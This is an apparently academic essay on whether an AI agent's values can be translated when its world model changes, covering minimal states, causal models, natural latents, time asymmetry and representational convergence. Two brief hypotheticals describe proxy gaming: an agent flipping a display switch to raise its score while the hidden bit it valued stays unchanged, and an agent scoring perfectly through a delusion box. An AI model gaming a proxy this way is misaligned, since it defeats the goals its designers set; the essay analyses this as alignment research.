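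The agent with the button also has an extra variable in its causal model, the hidden bit, which determines what a swap will display. The agent that can only wait has no evidence of a hidden bit, unless it has seen similar boxes.

Giving an agent more actions never merges states, as long as its observations stay the same. Two pasts are equivalent for an agent if every sequence of its actions gives the same probabilities for later observations after either past. An agent with only some of those actions has only some of those sequences, so any pasts that are equivalent for the first agent are also equivalent for the second. The agent with more actions must therefore distinguish every pair of pasts that the other agent must distinguish.

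This helps with translating values in one direction. Each of the stronger agent's states lies inside one of the weaker agent's, which gives an exact map from new states to old ones, of the kind De Blanc had to search for. An agent that wanted p to be 1 before it had the button can keep that goal after gaining it. But if an agent cares about q and then loses the button, its states no longer distinguish between different values of q.

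When two agents' available actions only partly overlap, neither agent's model maps exactly onto the other's. Suppose there is a third bit, r, and one agent can swap p with q while another can swap p with r. Each agent needs four states, but the first agent's states leave out r and the second's leave out q, so they share only the value of p. A model for both agents would need eight states.

### Allowing every possible action

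Allowing every action, instead of choosing a list of them, would make each minimal state as detailed as the full microstate. If two exact physical states of a system differ in any way, some imaginable action would make the difference show up in an observation, so the two would count as different minimal states.

If a cylinder holds a fixed quantity of gas, an agent with a piston and a thermometer can predict its readings from the gas's volume and temperature. Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that opens and shuts a tiny door for individual molecules, would need to know the molecules' positions and speeds. Allowing only actions that the laws of physics permit would merge states that no physical process could tell apart, such as two that differ only by a swap of identical particles. It would still leave a vast amount of molecular detail, and Woodward's weaker sense of "possible" would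 leave at least as much.

Ignoring small differences is not enough either. Suppose we treat two states as the same when their predictions differ by less than one percentage point. State A may match B, and B may match C, although A and C differ by more than a point, so somebody has to decide where to draw the boundaries. A level of description that contains people and trees therefore depends on some limit on actions or on precision, and Evans thinks an agent's body and instruments largely set that limit.

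### Which actions count as interventions

The minimal-state approach takes an agent's actions as given. A causal model, however, contains interventions, so its user has to decide which actions carry out which interventions. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) show in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* that this decision can easily become circular.

In one thought experiment, two researchers, Omar and Sofia, study quantities A and B. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that forcing B to equal 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A changes too. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. When he eventually finds an action that sets B to 5 without changing A, she takes this as proof that she was right. But she accepted only actions that fitted her prediction, and she could have done the same if B had caused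 A.

Sofia's mistake is hard to avoid. Jørgensen and colleagues consider four rules for matching actions to interventions, each of which looks reasonable:

1. If an action has exactly the result that the model predicts for some intervention, it counts as that intervention.
2. No action counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
3. Whether an action counts as a given intervention does not depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
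4. An action that creates dependencies the causal graph rules out does not count as an intervention.

Suppose an action changes something and the rules count it as intervention d. By rule 4, its result is consistent with the graph, so the model predicts exactly that result for some intervention b, perhaps one that alters every variable at once. By rule 1, the action counts as b if we consider b, and by rule 3 it still counts as d. Rule 2 then implies that b and d have the same predicted result, so the model's prediction for d was correct. No action that counts as an intervention can therefore contradict the model, so every model that fits the observational data will pass every experiment, whichever way its arrows point.

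To test a causal model, we have to give up at least one of the rules. One option is to drop rule 2. An action then counts as setting B to 5 if it makes B equal 5 when B would otherwise have varied, whatever else the action does. A model passes the test only if each available action behaves like an intervention on one variable. This makes the model testable, but the result depends on which actions are available.

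### Buttons that reverse an arrow

Jørgensen and colleagues give an extreme example, which we can picture as a box with a red light and a green light. The red light is on half the time. The wiring runs from red to green and turns the green light on with probability 0.6 if the red light is on and 0.4 if it is off. The box has four buttons, each of which affects both lights.

| Button | Chance that red is on | Chance that green is on |
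|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 |

To an agent who knows only the buttons, setting the green light seems to affect the red one, but setting the red light leaves the green one at its usual 0.5. A model with an arrow from green to red correctly predicts the result of all four buttons, while a model with an arrow from red to green, which matches the actual wiring, gets all four wrong. The agent's causal arrow is the reverse of an electrician's, although both remember the past and plan for the future.

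Woodward's conditions would disqualify the buttons, because each affects both lights separately, but someone who had no other way to act on the box could not discover this. The example is also contrived. Jørgensen and colleagues call the buttons fine-tuned and note that other researchers have suggested that real causal models may exclude such tuning. A fifth button that acted only on the red light, turning it on, would reveal the tuning, since the green light would then come on with probability 0.6. But neither arrow would predict the effects of all five buttons, so the agent would need a more detailed model. Extra actions can therefore rule out a causal graph without leaving another that works over the same variables.

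### Variables that are too coarse

In Jørgensen and colleagues' simplified model, total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL. An extra unit of LDL raises a heart disease score by 2, and an extra unit of HDL lowers it by 1. LDL and HDL vary independently and by the same amount, so among untreated people, an extra unit of total cholesterol is associated with a score 0.5 higher on average.

The effect of raising total cholesterol by one unit depends on which component increases. If the increase is all LDL, the score rises by 2, and if it is all HDL, the score falls by 1. If a food adds half a unit of each, the score rises by 2 × ½ − ½ = ½, which exactly matches the observational data. An agent that had only this food could treat total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and never make a wrong prediction, but an agent that can change LDL and HDL separately could not. Jørgensen and colleagues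 show that without rule 2, neither direction of arrow between total cholesterol and heart disease gives this second agent a valid model, so it has to split total cholesterol into LDL and HDL.

Another option is to count only the simplest action that brings about a given change. This agrees with common sense in many cases. For example, if people in a study of smoking took up vigorous exercise to compensate, we would not regard the study as a test of smoking alone. But agents may differ about which action is simplest. Suppose there are three places on the left, two with a reward and one with a penalty, and three on the right with the proportions reversed. An agent that wanders at random will find a reward on two thirds of its visits to the left. If the simplest way to go left is to choose one of the three places at random, a model in which the side causes the reward predicts correctly. If the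 simplest way is to take the fewest steps, and the nearest place on the left has the penalty, the model's prediction is wrong. An agent that started somewhere else might reach a different conclusion.

Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that a system has no single correct causal representation. They accept that scientists manage well in practice, because training and experimental protocols restrict which actions count as interventions. But they doubt that a language model proposing experiments and a scientist carrying them out would share all these conventions. The same doubt applies to any two agents with different histories, including agents that might need to translate each other's values.

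### The causal coarsening theorem

*Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) proposes a method of constructing variables from data, for images that influence someone's behaviour. The method groups images in two ways. In the observational partition, two images belong together if the behaviour is equally likely after either one appears. In the causal partition, they belong together if the behaviour is equally likely after an experimenter produces either one without disturbing other influences on the behaviour.

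In their main example, images may contain a vertical bar, a horizontal bar, both or neither. A hidden factor, present half the time, puts a vertical bar in the image and also makes the behaviour more likely. A horizontal bar itself makes the behaviour more likely. Suppose the behaviour has a baseline probability of 0.1, the hidden factor adds 0.4 and a horizontal bar adds 0.3.

| Image | Chance of the behaviour when the image appears naturally | Chance when an experimenter makes the image |
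|---|---|---|
| Neither bar | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Vertical only | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Horizontal only | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The images fall into four observational classes but only two causal ones, because drawing a vertical bar does not produce the hidden factor. The variable that matters for interventions is whether the image contains a horizontal bar, and nobody has to specify it in advance.

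The causal coarsening theorem states that, for almost all probability distributions with a given observational partition, the causal partition results from merging whole observational classes. An experimenter therefore needs to test only one image from each observational class. Chalupka and colleagues assume that images and behaviour take discrete values, that there are finitely many hidden factors, and that the behaviour comes after the image and is not represented in it. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) extends the theorem to cases where both the cause and the effect have to be constructed. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) extends it to continuous quantities by sorting them into bins, which someone has to choose.

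"Almost all" means that the exceptions have measure zero, like a single point on a dartboard. If a horizontal bar added 0.4 in the example instead of 0.3, images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar would both have a natural probability of 0.5. They would then belong to the same observational class, even though making an image with only a vertical bar gives a probability of 0.3 and making one with only a horizontal bar gives 0.7. Such an exact coincidence is unlikely to arise by chance but could occur in a system designed to balance two influences.

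The theorem is compatible with the result about minimal states, even though experiments merge classes in the theorem and extra actions split them in the earlier result. An experimenter who draws a vertical bar destroys its value as evidence of the hidden factor, but an agent that acts after seeing an image can still use everything the image indicated. An agent needs to know about both bars to predict the behaviour after a natural image. Chalupka and colleagues call the extra predictive information in the vertical bar a spurious correlate, and prove that this and the causal variable together carry everything the image indicates about the behaviour.

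Two agents with the same images, the same power to alter them and an interest in the same behaviour would thus arrive at the same causal variable, but they might not if they were interested in different effects. Chalupka and colleagues point out that seeing a barometer's needle may well cause someone to pack an umbrella. The needle's position is therefore a causal variable for predicting whether someone packs an umbrella, but not for predicting storms.

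### What capable agents have to learn

Richens and Everitt's theorem gives a reason to expect more agreement than this. It shows that a causal model can be recovered from an agent's choices if they remain good after a wide range of changes to the environment. The changes include setting a variable to a fixed value, altering it by a rule that ignores all other variables (such as adding 2, or swapping 0 and 1), and random mixtures of these. The agent does not practise in the new conditions.

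The example of the neighbour and the convalescent man can show how such an agent's choices reveal its causal model. Suppose the agent has to guess each evening whether the man is in good spirits. It learns that someone has sent the neighbour round and that, with probability r, someone has also given the man news that is certain to depress him. If visits cause good spirits, the chance of good spirits is 0.9 × (1 − r), and the best guess changes from "good" to "low" when r passes about 0.44 (1 − 0.5/0.9). If visits have no influence on his mood, the chance is 0.5 × (1 − r), and the best guess is "low" whenever r is above zero. An onlooker can work out the 0.9 or the 0.5 just from how the guesses change with r. Richens and Everitt's proof relies on such switching points, and they have also tested the method on simulated data from randomly generated environments.

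The reconstruction covers only variables that influence the agent's utility, and it requires a task in which the best decision depends on the state of the environment. It also has exceptions of measure zero. For example, a variable that changes how widely an outcome varies, but not its average, may not affect the choices of an agent that maximises average utility. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to choose well after any of these changes, for any utility function over the same variables. They describe the agent's policy as informationally equivalent to a causal model, meaning that someone could recover the model from the policy, even if the agent never consults a graph.

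The changes in the theorem happen to the environment, and the agent need not be able to make them. This partly supports the 1993 claim about agents with different powers. Suppose an agent cannot press the swap button, but other people press it and announce each press. To predict the display, the agent needs the same four states as someone who has the button. A weak agent can therefore have the same causal model as a strong agent if it has to cope with the same changes. If nobody ever presses the button, the theorem does not require the weak agent to represent q.

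So the theorem implies convergence only among agents that share a set of variables and face the same range of changes. Richens and Everitt also take as given what counts as an intervention on each variable, which Jørgensen and colleagues show is a substantial assumption.

Later work relaxes other conditions. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up for tasks in which the agent's decision affects its utility through the environment, a case the original proof excluded. *General agents contain world models* considers a range of goals instead of a range of changes. It shows that an agent able to achieve many different multi-step goals must have a predictive model of its environment, and that more complex goals require a more accurate model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents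 that see only part of their environment.

The model in these results on goals gives the probability of each next state after each of the agent's own actions, so two agents with different bodies could both satisfy the theorem and have different models, like the agents that could swap p with q or p with r. The results support convergence most strongly for agents with the same actions. An agent that improves its world model may not keep the same actions, because better models often make new ones possible. Doctors who learned to measure LDL and HDL separately could look for treatments that changed one more than the other, and a model based on total cholesterol would not have predicted the effects of those treatments. De Blanc left aside agents that acquire new motors, but an agent that learns better physics may well acquire them.

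## Whether purely predictive structure avoids dependence on the observer

If an agent's available interventions help determine its causal model, one option is to translate values through structure that observations alone determine. Natural latents are the best-developed proposal of this kind. Wentworth and Lorell have proved conditions under which a hidden variable in one model must have a counterpart in another.

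### What natural latents guarantee

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. A hidden, or latent, variable mediates between the parts if they are independent given its value. In a gas at equilibrium, for example, the molecules in two well-separated regions are independent given the temperature. A variable is redundant if either part alone is enough to determine it. Temperature is also approximately redundant, since a thermometer in either region gives the same reading. A latent variable that is both a mediator and redundant is called a natural latent.

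Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. The proof is short when there are two parts, X₁ and X₂. Let Λ be the mediator and R the redundant variable, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). For a given value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But both equal R, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant. R is therefore constant for each value of Λ, which means that Λ determines R.

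If Alice's latent is natural, any latent Bob uses to explain the connection between the parts must determine hers. She knows this without seeing his model. If her utility function depends only on her latent, Bob can evaluate it exactly.

Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's only if hers is a natural latent. X₁ mediates between X₁ and X₂, because once we know X₁, we learn nothing more about it from X₂. X₂ mediates for the same reason. Bob can therefore use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, so Alice's latent must be a function of each. This makes her latent redundant. Wentworth and Lorell already require it to mediate, so it is natural.

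A natural latent is available to Bob whether he thinks visits cause the convalescent man's good spirits or good spirits bring visits. Alice and Bob could therefore disagree about which way causation runs, as Price's time-reversed agents disagree with us, and still share the variable. However, the variable leaves out the direction of causation, so a neighbour who wanted to help the man could not express that wish in terms of it.

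Exact natural latents are also rare. If f₁(X₁) always equals f₂(X₂) and neither is constant, some values of X₁ must rule out some values of X₂. In the diary of visits and moods, every combination occurs on some days, so there is no exact natural latent. If Alice uses the visit as her latent and Bob uses the mood, knowing Bob's latent still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about Alice's, nearly half that of a fair coin toss.

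The theorems hold approximately when the errors are small. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. She flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always have the same majority, and on average one batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The theorem implies that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

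### When the old model's predictions were wrong

The guarantee requires Alice and Bob to assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about other observations. This restriction is serious because an agent usually replaces its world model to predict better. De Blanc's corridor agent expected to get from one wall to the other in three steps, then learned that it takes four. Its old and new models assign different probabilities to its sensor readings on the way, so the theorem does not cover those readings.

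Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists who want their concepts to last should use natural latents over parts of the world that their theory predicts correctly. A later theory that also predicts those parts, and explains the connection between them, must then contain the same variables. This seems right, but the scientists must judge in advance which of their predictions will survive. Agents can also gather different statistics by acting differently on the same system, so leaving interventions out of the theory does not remove their influence on the data.

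Even when the theorem applies, the translation may not preserve what Alice values. The theorem guarantees that Bob's model contains the information in her variable, but the thing she cares about may not exist. Suppose Alice believes that a restless ghost knocks in her attic and cellar, always in both at once, and she wants the ghost to be calm. Bob, a plumber, blames air in the pipes. If nothing else connects the noises, the ghost's mood is a natural latent over them, and Bob's variable determines it. Alice's goal then translates into getting the air out of the pipes. That would stop the knocking, but it wouldn't give Alice the calm ghost she wanted, because there is no ghost.

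An exact natural latent is also a function of X₁ alone, so a utility function defined on it is a utility function on X₁. If X₁ is a stream of sensor readings, the agent can get a perfect score by using a delusion box. Avoiding this requires X₁ to be a part of the world beyond the sensors, and Alice and Bob must already agree on which part.

### The division into parts

Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents can agree on how to divide their observations into parts. This assumption matters a lot, as a small example shows. Someone tosses two fair coins independently, calls the results a and b, and writes each result down twice, giving four records.

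| First part | Second part | Natural latent | Information it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of a and one of b | The other copy of each | a and b together | 2 bits |
| Both copies of a | Both copies of b | None needed beyond a constant | 0 bits |
| One copy of a | The other copy of a and both copies of b | a | 1 bit |

In the first row, each part contains both results, and the parts are independent given those results. In the second, the parts are already independent, so a constant trivially satisfies both conditions. In the third, the parts share only *a*.

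There are seven ways to divide the four records into two parts. The natural latent is a and b together in two of them, a alone in two, b alone in two, and only a constant in one. If we treat each record as a separate part, there is no natural latent, because only a constant can be read off every record, and a constant does not explain why the two copies of a always match.

All these divisions use the same records with the same probabilities. Suppose Alice divides them as in the first row and wants b to be 1, while Bob divides them as in the second. Bob's parts are independent, so his model needs no latent variable and has none that corresponds to b. He could restate Alice's goal in terms of the written records, but then he could achieve it by altering them.

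One reply is that space and time supply the division. Sensors are in particular places, and Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the parts as separated in space or time, although their mathematics does not require this. If one copy of each result is in London and the other is in Paris, their locations support the division in the first row. This is a good way to decide which records belong together, and it relies on facts that would be the same if nobody had thought about them.

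But geography does not determine how large the parts should be. In an ideal gas at 300 kelvin, a temperature estimate based on the energy of one molecule would typically be wrong by about 245 kelvin, and one based on a million molecules by about a quarter of a kelvin. Temperature is therefore very nearly a natural latent over large regions of the gas, but far from one over single molecules. Wentworth and Lorell notice the same effect with a loaded die. Treating 1,000 rolls as 1,000 parts gives a poor bound on the error, so they recommend treating them as two batches of 500.

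An agent's instruments influence how large a region it observes at once, as Evans argued about the variables in causal models. Using natural latents therefore replaces the choice of which interventions to allow with a choice of which parts to compare. Given the probabilities and a division into parts, anyone can work out whether there is a natural latent and what it is, so the result is not a matter of opinion. The division works like one of Ismael's frames of reference, and the joint probabilities of all four records are the structure that the frames share. But an agent that had stored only a could not use these probabilities to recover b.

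### Predicting forwards and backwards

Mediation and redundancy do not refer to time, so agents oriented oppositely in time would find the same natural latents if they divided the world the same way. This isn't true of minimal states, because an agent with the reverse orientation would have to summarise the future to work out the past.

Crutchfield, Ellison and Mahoney (2009) show in *Time's Barbed Arrow* that the two can differ in size, using a source of random symbols. With its parameters set to one half, the source emits the block 11 half the time and the blocks 001 and 011 a quarter of the time each, with no gaps between blocks. Someone who reads forwards and has worked out where the blocks begin needs three states: at the start of a block, about to read the middle symbol of a three-symbol block, or about to read the last 1 of a block.

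Reading backwards takes four states. A backward reader who finds that a block ends in two 1s doesn't yet know whether the block is 11 or 011, and has to keep track of that uncertainty. On average, the forward reader stores 1.52 bits and the backward reader 1.85 bits. Both directions are equally hard to predict, since each symbol brings 0.6 bits of new information either way.

Neither reader's states determine the other's. Crutchfield and colleagues' figures imply that knowing the backward state leaves 0.28 bits of uncertainty about the forward one, and knowing the forward state leaves 0.6 bits about the backward one. A utility function defined on one set of states may therefore have no exact equivalent on the other. Crutchfield and colleagues also construct a larger model that tracks both readers' states and so includes everything either reader needs. It has five combined states and 2.12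 bits of memory.

The two readers can't use an exact natural latent instead, with the past as one part and the future as the other, because none exists here. Both readers can always tell whether the next symbol, reading forwards, is the last 1 of a block. This is the most information that the past alone and the future alone both determine exactly, and it amounts to 0.97 bits. But the past and future share 1.25 bits of information, so this variable doesn't explain all of the connection between them. In this example, the structure that doesn't depend on the direction of time leaves out part of what a good predictor needs.

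The extra memory needed for one direction can disappear when the predictor's memory is quantum, as Thompson, Garner and colleagues (2017) found in *Causal Asymmetry in a Quantum World*. The extra memory therefore may not reflect a direction in the process itself. In the simplest version of their example, someone tosses a fair coin repeatedly, writes 1 or 0 for each toss, and replaces the first 0 in every run of 0s with a 2. To predict the next symbol, a forward reader has to remember only whether the last one was a 1, which takes 1 bit. A backward reader has to distinguish all three symbols, which takes 1.5 bits. By Thompson and colleagues' formula, a quantum memory needs about 0.81 bits in either direction.

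They also prove that, for any process, the best quantum model in the harder direction needs no more memory than the best ordinary model in the easier one. They leave open whether quantum models of some processes still need more memory in one direction than in the other. Two readers with equal memory can still use different states. In the coin example, the quantum model uses two states forwards and three backwards, so a translator would still have to relate one set to the other.

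The kind of memory, classical or quantum, can even reverse which of two tasks is harder. *Causal Asymmetry of Classical and Quantum Autonomous Agents* (Kechrimparis, Gu and Kwon, 2023) compares the memory needed to turn one process into another with the memory needed to turn it back. Turning a clock that cycles through 0, 1, 2, 3 into one that alternates between 0 and 1 takes no memory. Going the other way takes 1 bit, because a 0 on the second clock could correspond to either 0 or 2 on the first.

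For a more complicated family of processes, converting A to B with ordinary memory takes more memory than converting B to A, and the gap can grow without limit. With quantum memory, converting A to B can take almost no memory, while converting B to A takes at least 0.55 bits. If observers inferred the direction of causation from whichever conversion was simpler, their answer would therefore depend on whether they used ordinary or quantum memory.

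### Why trained systems often agree

These difficulties might matter little if different minds end up with the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell give several reasons to think they often do. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have a short list of likely meanings before they hear it. Researchers have found representations of human concepts inside neural networks. Different networks also seem to represent things in similar ways, which led Huh and colleagues to propose in 2024 that increasingly capable models are converging on one statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

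Sceptics argued in 2026 that the networks agree because they learn from the same human-scale world. People photograph cars and write about them, so a network trained on the photographs and one trained on the writing will both learn to represent cars. Human eyes, cameras and interests determined what went into both collections. On this view, networks trained on quantum simulations or maps of distant galaxies might learn quite different concepts. Evidence from babies can't decide the question, because babies have the same kind of bodies and surroundings as the adults who teach them.

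The evidence from networks is also weaker than it first appeared. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some common measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even if their representations are unrelated. Wider networks produce more similarity by chance, and deeper ones have more layers, so researchers who report the best match between any two layers have more pairs to choose from. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data, for example so that images no longer matched their captions, and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled scores.

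After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Networks still matched in which items were most similar to which, but not in how far apart the items were. Two maps could similarly show the same nearest neighbours for each town but differ on every distance. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also distinguishes agreement about relations from agreement about distances, and notes that the measures Gröger and colleagues contrast differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

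Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, think the correction may have removed too much. In one family of language models, the correction turned a strong upward trend (0.68) into a strong downward one (−0.85), and they could predict the drop from features of the individual models. When they compared layers at a fixed depth instead of searching for the best match, the trend kept its original direction. They conclude that the question of convergence in overall structure is still open. There is therefore good evidence that networks agree about close neighbours, but this is much weaker than evidence that one network's variables are functions of another's.

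Molecules are not objects of everyday experience, so they offer a better test of the sceptics' explanation. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some read chemical formulas written as strings of text and others read the positions of atoms in space, yet the two kinds agreed more closely than language and vision models do. Among models of materials, those that predicted energies more accurately were also more similar to the best model. Convergence therefore isn't limited to photographs and prose about ordinary things.

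But training data shaped these models more than their design did. A model trained on small molecules differed from nearly all the models trained on materials, including one with a very similar design. When the researchers tested models on structures very unlike their training data, nearly all of them produced similar representations that contained little information. Agreement between models can therefore come from a shared lack of information as well as from learning the same structure. Many of the models also learned from simulations that people had designed using existing physical theory.

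The sceptics' explanation thus seems too narrow if it refers only to the human scale, but they are probably right that shared data explains much of the agreement. This may be enough for a person and a machine that learn from the same records. It is less reassuring when new instruments lead an agent to revise its world model, because the old and new models will have learned from different data.

Shared data can also influence the division into parts. A test that compares how networks represent images and captions treats each image and its caption as two views of one scene. As with the four records of a and b, the variable that both parts reveal depends on what people chose to record in both. Here, it depends on what the photographer framed and what the writer thought worth mentioning. For example, a caption may mention the dog but not the number of leaves on the tree behind it, although the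 photograph shows both.

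## The argument against causal structure as a target for translating values

An agent's causal model depends on which way the agent faces in time, which actions it can perform and which variables it uses. If good models can differ in these ways, causal structure may not be the common ground that value translation needs. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. A canonical target must be the same for every adequate modeller of the world.
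2. Interventional structure varies with the modeller's orientation in time, available actions and chosen variables.
3. No fact about the world alone selects one of these choices as correct.
4. Different choices can give the same value different translations.
5. Causal structure is therefore not a canonical target.

This argument is a reconstruction. The first three premises come from people working on separate problems, and the fourth rests on examples. Nobody appears to have combined them into an argument about values.

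### Where the premises come from

The demand that a target suit every modeller comes from Wentworth and Lorell, who would not accept a translation that works only for the models Bob is likely to have. They require little of Bob's model beyond agreement with Alice's about certain observations. Models that fit the same observations can disagree about interventions, so causal structure fails this standard even without an argument about agents.

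More observation may not help a learner predict what happens under intervention. Khanzadeh and colleagues consider situations that arise only when somebody intervenes. They prove that, whatever method a learner uses to draw conclusions from observations, the true system may be one for which the learner's expected error rate about interventions is at least half the largest rate at which two models that fit the data disagree. More data of the same kind can't bring this bound down to zero. An adequate model must therefore be right about interventions as well as observations if the argument is to be about agency.

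Evans comes closest to stating the whole second premise, since he holds that causal claims depend on both an agent's physical constitution and its orientation in time. Milburn and colleagues go further and hold that the truth of causal claims depends on the agent's internal physical states.

*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) describes systems in which causal relations between measured quantities are undefined until someone specifies which "elementary actions" count as interventions on them. According to the paper, questions such as whether income influences life expectancy are troublesome because this specification is missing. A pay rise, a lottery win and longer working hours all raise income, but they may affect life expectancy differently. *Green and grue causal variables* addresses the choice of variables. It extends a result by Peter Spirtes, who showed that two different sets of variables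 can describe the same causal system equally well, with a non-trivial rule for converting between them.

Spirtes's result also suggests that there is no correct set of variables, which supports the third premise. Price supports the premise for agents that differ from us in orientation or in what they can know, writing that "there's no objective sense in which we are right and they are wrong". Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, compare causal learning with vision. The visual system works out an object's three-dimensional shape from flat images, and the object has a single shape. On an interventionist view, they say, there may be no single causal structure, independent of agents, for causal learning to recover. They cite the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argued that very different relations can support interventions, from colliding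 billiard balls to people's beliefs and desires. This variety gives the premise less support than it needs, since there could be many kinds of causal relation and still a fact about each.

The fourth premise is necessary because some differences between models are harmless. Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers show different numbers for the same afternoon, but a preference for warm afternoons stays the same when converted from one scale to the other. Causal structure is a poor target only if the differences between models change what an agent ends up wanting.

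### A goal that disappears with a button

The box displays one fairly tossed bit, p, and hides another, q. An agent with a button that swaps them needs four states to predict the display, one for each combination of p and q, but an agent that can only wait needs two, one for each value of p. Suppose an agent with the button wants q to be 1, then loses the button and restates its goal in terms of the two states it still needs for prediction.

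De Blanc's rule gives a new state the average utility of the old states it corresponds to. When p is 0, these are (0, 0), which is worth 0, and (0, 1), which is worth 1, so

U(p = 0) = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½.

The sum for p = 1 is the same. The agent now has a constant utility function, so it has no reason to prefer one thing to another. If it gets the button back and translates again, all four states will be worth ½, and it will no longer have its old goal even though it could act on it.

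De Blanc's corridor example suggests a way to notice such a loss. He points out that translating an old state into the new model and back nearly recovers the original information. The end squares return to themselves with probability close to 1, and the inner squares with probability about 0.85. For the box, the same round trip returns a state to itself only half the time, so the agent could tell that its new states leave something out.

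The agent may also end up with a misleading goal, pursuing what was only evidence about q. Suppose that q matches p 80% of the time. The translated utility is then 0.8 when the display shows 1 and 0.2 when it shows 0. Later the agent acquires a switch that sets the display to 1 without changing the hidden bit. Whenever the display shows 0, the agent will use the switch to raise its score from 0.2 to 0.8, although the chance that q is 1 is still 0.2.

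People have goals like this. Someone may hope that a friend who emigrated and broke off contact is happy, knowing that she will never hear from him or be able to do anything for him. His happiness makes no difference to anything she will observe, so a model that kept only what helps her predict her own future would omit it. She can still care about it because she doesn't delete beliefs when they stop being useful for prediction.

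The agent that lost its button could likewise keep its old four-state model as a record of what it wants and use the smaller model for prediction. The example therefore counts more against storing values in minimal states than against translating them at all. The difficulty is worse when the values pass to a different agent that never had the button, because that agent may have no variable for q in which to keep the record.

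### A goal that depends on what is held fixed

The lamp with a push-button obeys the law that t0 + c + t1 is even, where t0 is the lamp's earlier state, c is the button and t1 is the lamp's later state. An agent that takes the earlier state as given will conclude that a press affects the later state, and an agent that takes the later state as given will conclude that a press affects the earlier one. The table gives the utility of each permitted history for two goals, that the lamp is on later and that a press caused it to be on later.

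| t0 | c | t1 | Lamp on later | Press brought this about, holding t0 fixed | Press brought this about, holding t1 fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both agents score the goal about the lamp's later state the same way, but in the second row they disagree about the other goal. The agent that holds t0 fixed reasons that without the press the lamp would have stayed off. The agent that holds t1 fixed reasons that without the press the lamp would have been on all along, so the press made no difference to whether it was on later. For this agent, no history satisfies the other goal.

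A translator might try to preserve the goal by looking for whatever a press does bring about in the second agent's model. That would give a score of 1 to the last row, where the press makes the lamp have been on earlier. But the lamp in that row ends up off, the opposite of what the original agent wanted.

The choice of variables can also change a goal. Suppose 3 litres of hot water and 1 litre of cold run into a bath each minute, and someone wants to raise the total to 6 litres a minute while interfering with as few things as possible. One plumber describes the bath by its hot flow and its cold flow, and another by the total flow and the excess of hot over cold. Raising the hot flow to 5 changes one of the first plumber's variables but both of the second's, since the total rises from 4 to 6 and the excess from 2 to 4. Raising each flow by 1 changes both of the first plumber's variables but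 only the total for the second. The plumbers therefore disagree about which action interferes less, even though they can convert each other's figures exactly.

### Agreement between an agent and its successor

These examples support the fourth premise, but it is less clear that translating values requires a target shared by every adequate modeller. An agent that replaces its world model only needs to agree with its earlier self. Ismael remarks that invariance is always relative to a class of transformations, so what viewpoints have in common depends on which viewpoints we include. She adds that people who communicate have to know what their own viewpoints share, but not how the world looks to creatures they have no reason to talk to.

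If we consider only an agent and its successors, we can leave out time-reversed agents. The old agent and the new one live where entropy rises in the same direction, so they remember the same past and plan for the same future. Price can accept this, because he denies only that causation has an objectivity "more metaphysically robust" than the kind built on circumstances that speakers happen to share. An agent that wants to keep its goals does not need the more robust kind.

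The class of successors may still be large. De Blanc suggests that a programmer could specify a utility function on one comprehensible ontology and have it translated into many others before anyone turns the agent on. But all of these ontologies would have the same motor and sensor symbols, so only the hidden states would differ.

An agent could also apply a test like Khanzadeh and colleagues' only to the interventions its values concern and ignore disagreements about the rest.

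However, a certificate of agreement is sound only if the true system was among the candidates at the start. In some of Khanzadeh and colleagues' tests, a neural network bypassed an internal unit that every candidate model relied on. Certificates about interventions on that unit could then be false with no sign of error, though twenty further interventions chosen at random exposed 69% of them. An agent in an ontological crisis has just learned that its old list of candidates didn't include the truth, so it has reason to doubt the new list too and should keep testing after the models agree.

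### Translating the frame along with the values

The two agents in the lamp example disagree only because each leaves out what it holds fixed. If we restate the goal as "a press made the difference to the lamp's being on later, holding its earlier state fixed", both will give 1 to the second row and 0 to the others. The agent that normally holds the later state fixed may find this an odd goal, but it can work out which histories satisfy it.

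Simultaneity also depends on the observer, and people already translate values that refer to it. Suppose a couple want two fireworks to go off at the same moment, and by the clocks on the ground they do. A passenger on a fast enough train will say that they went off at different moments. The couple's wish can still be translated, because they want the fireworks to go off together by the ground clocks, and the passenger can calculate whether this happened.

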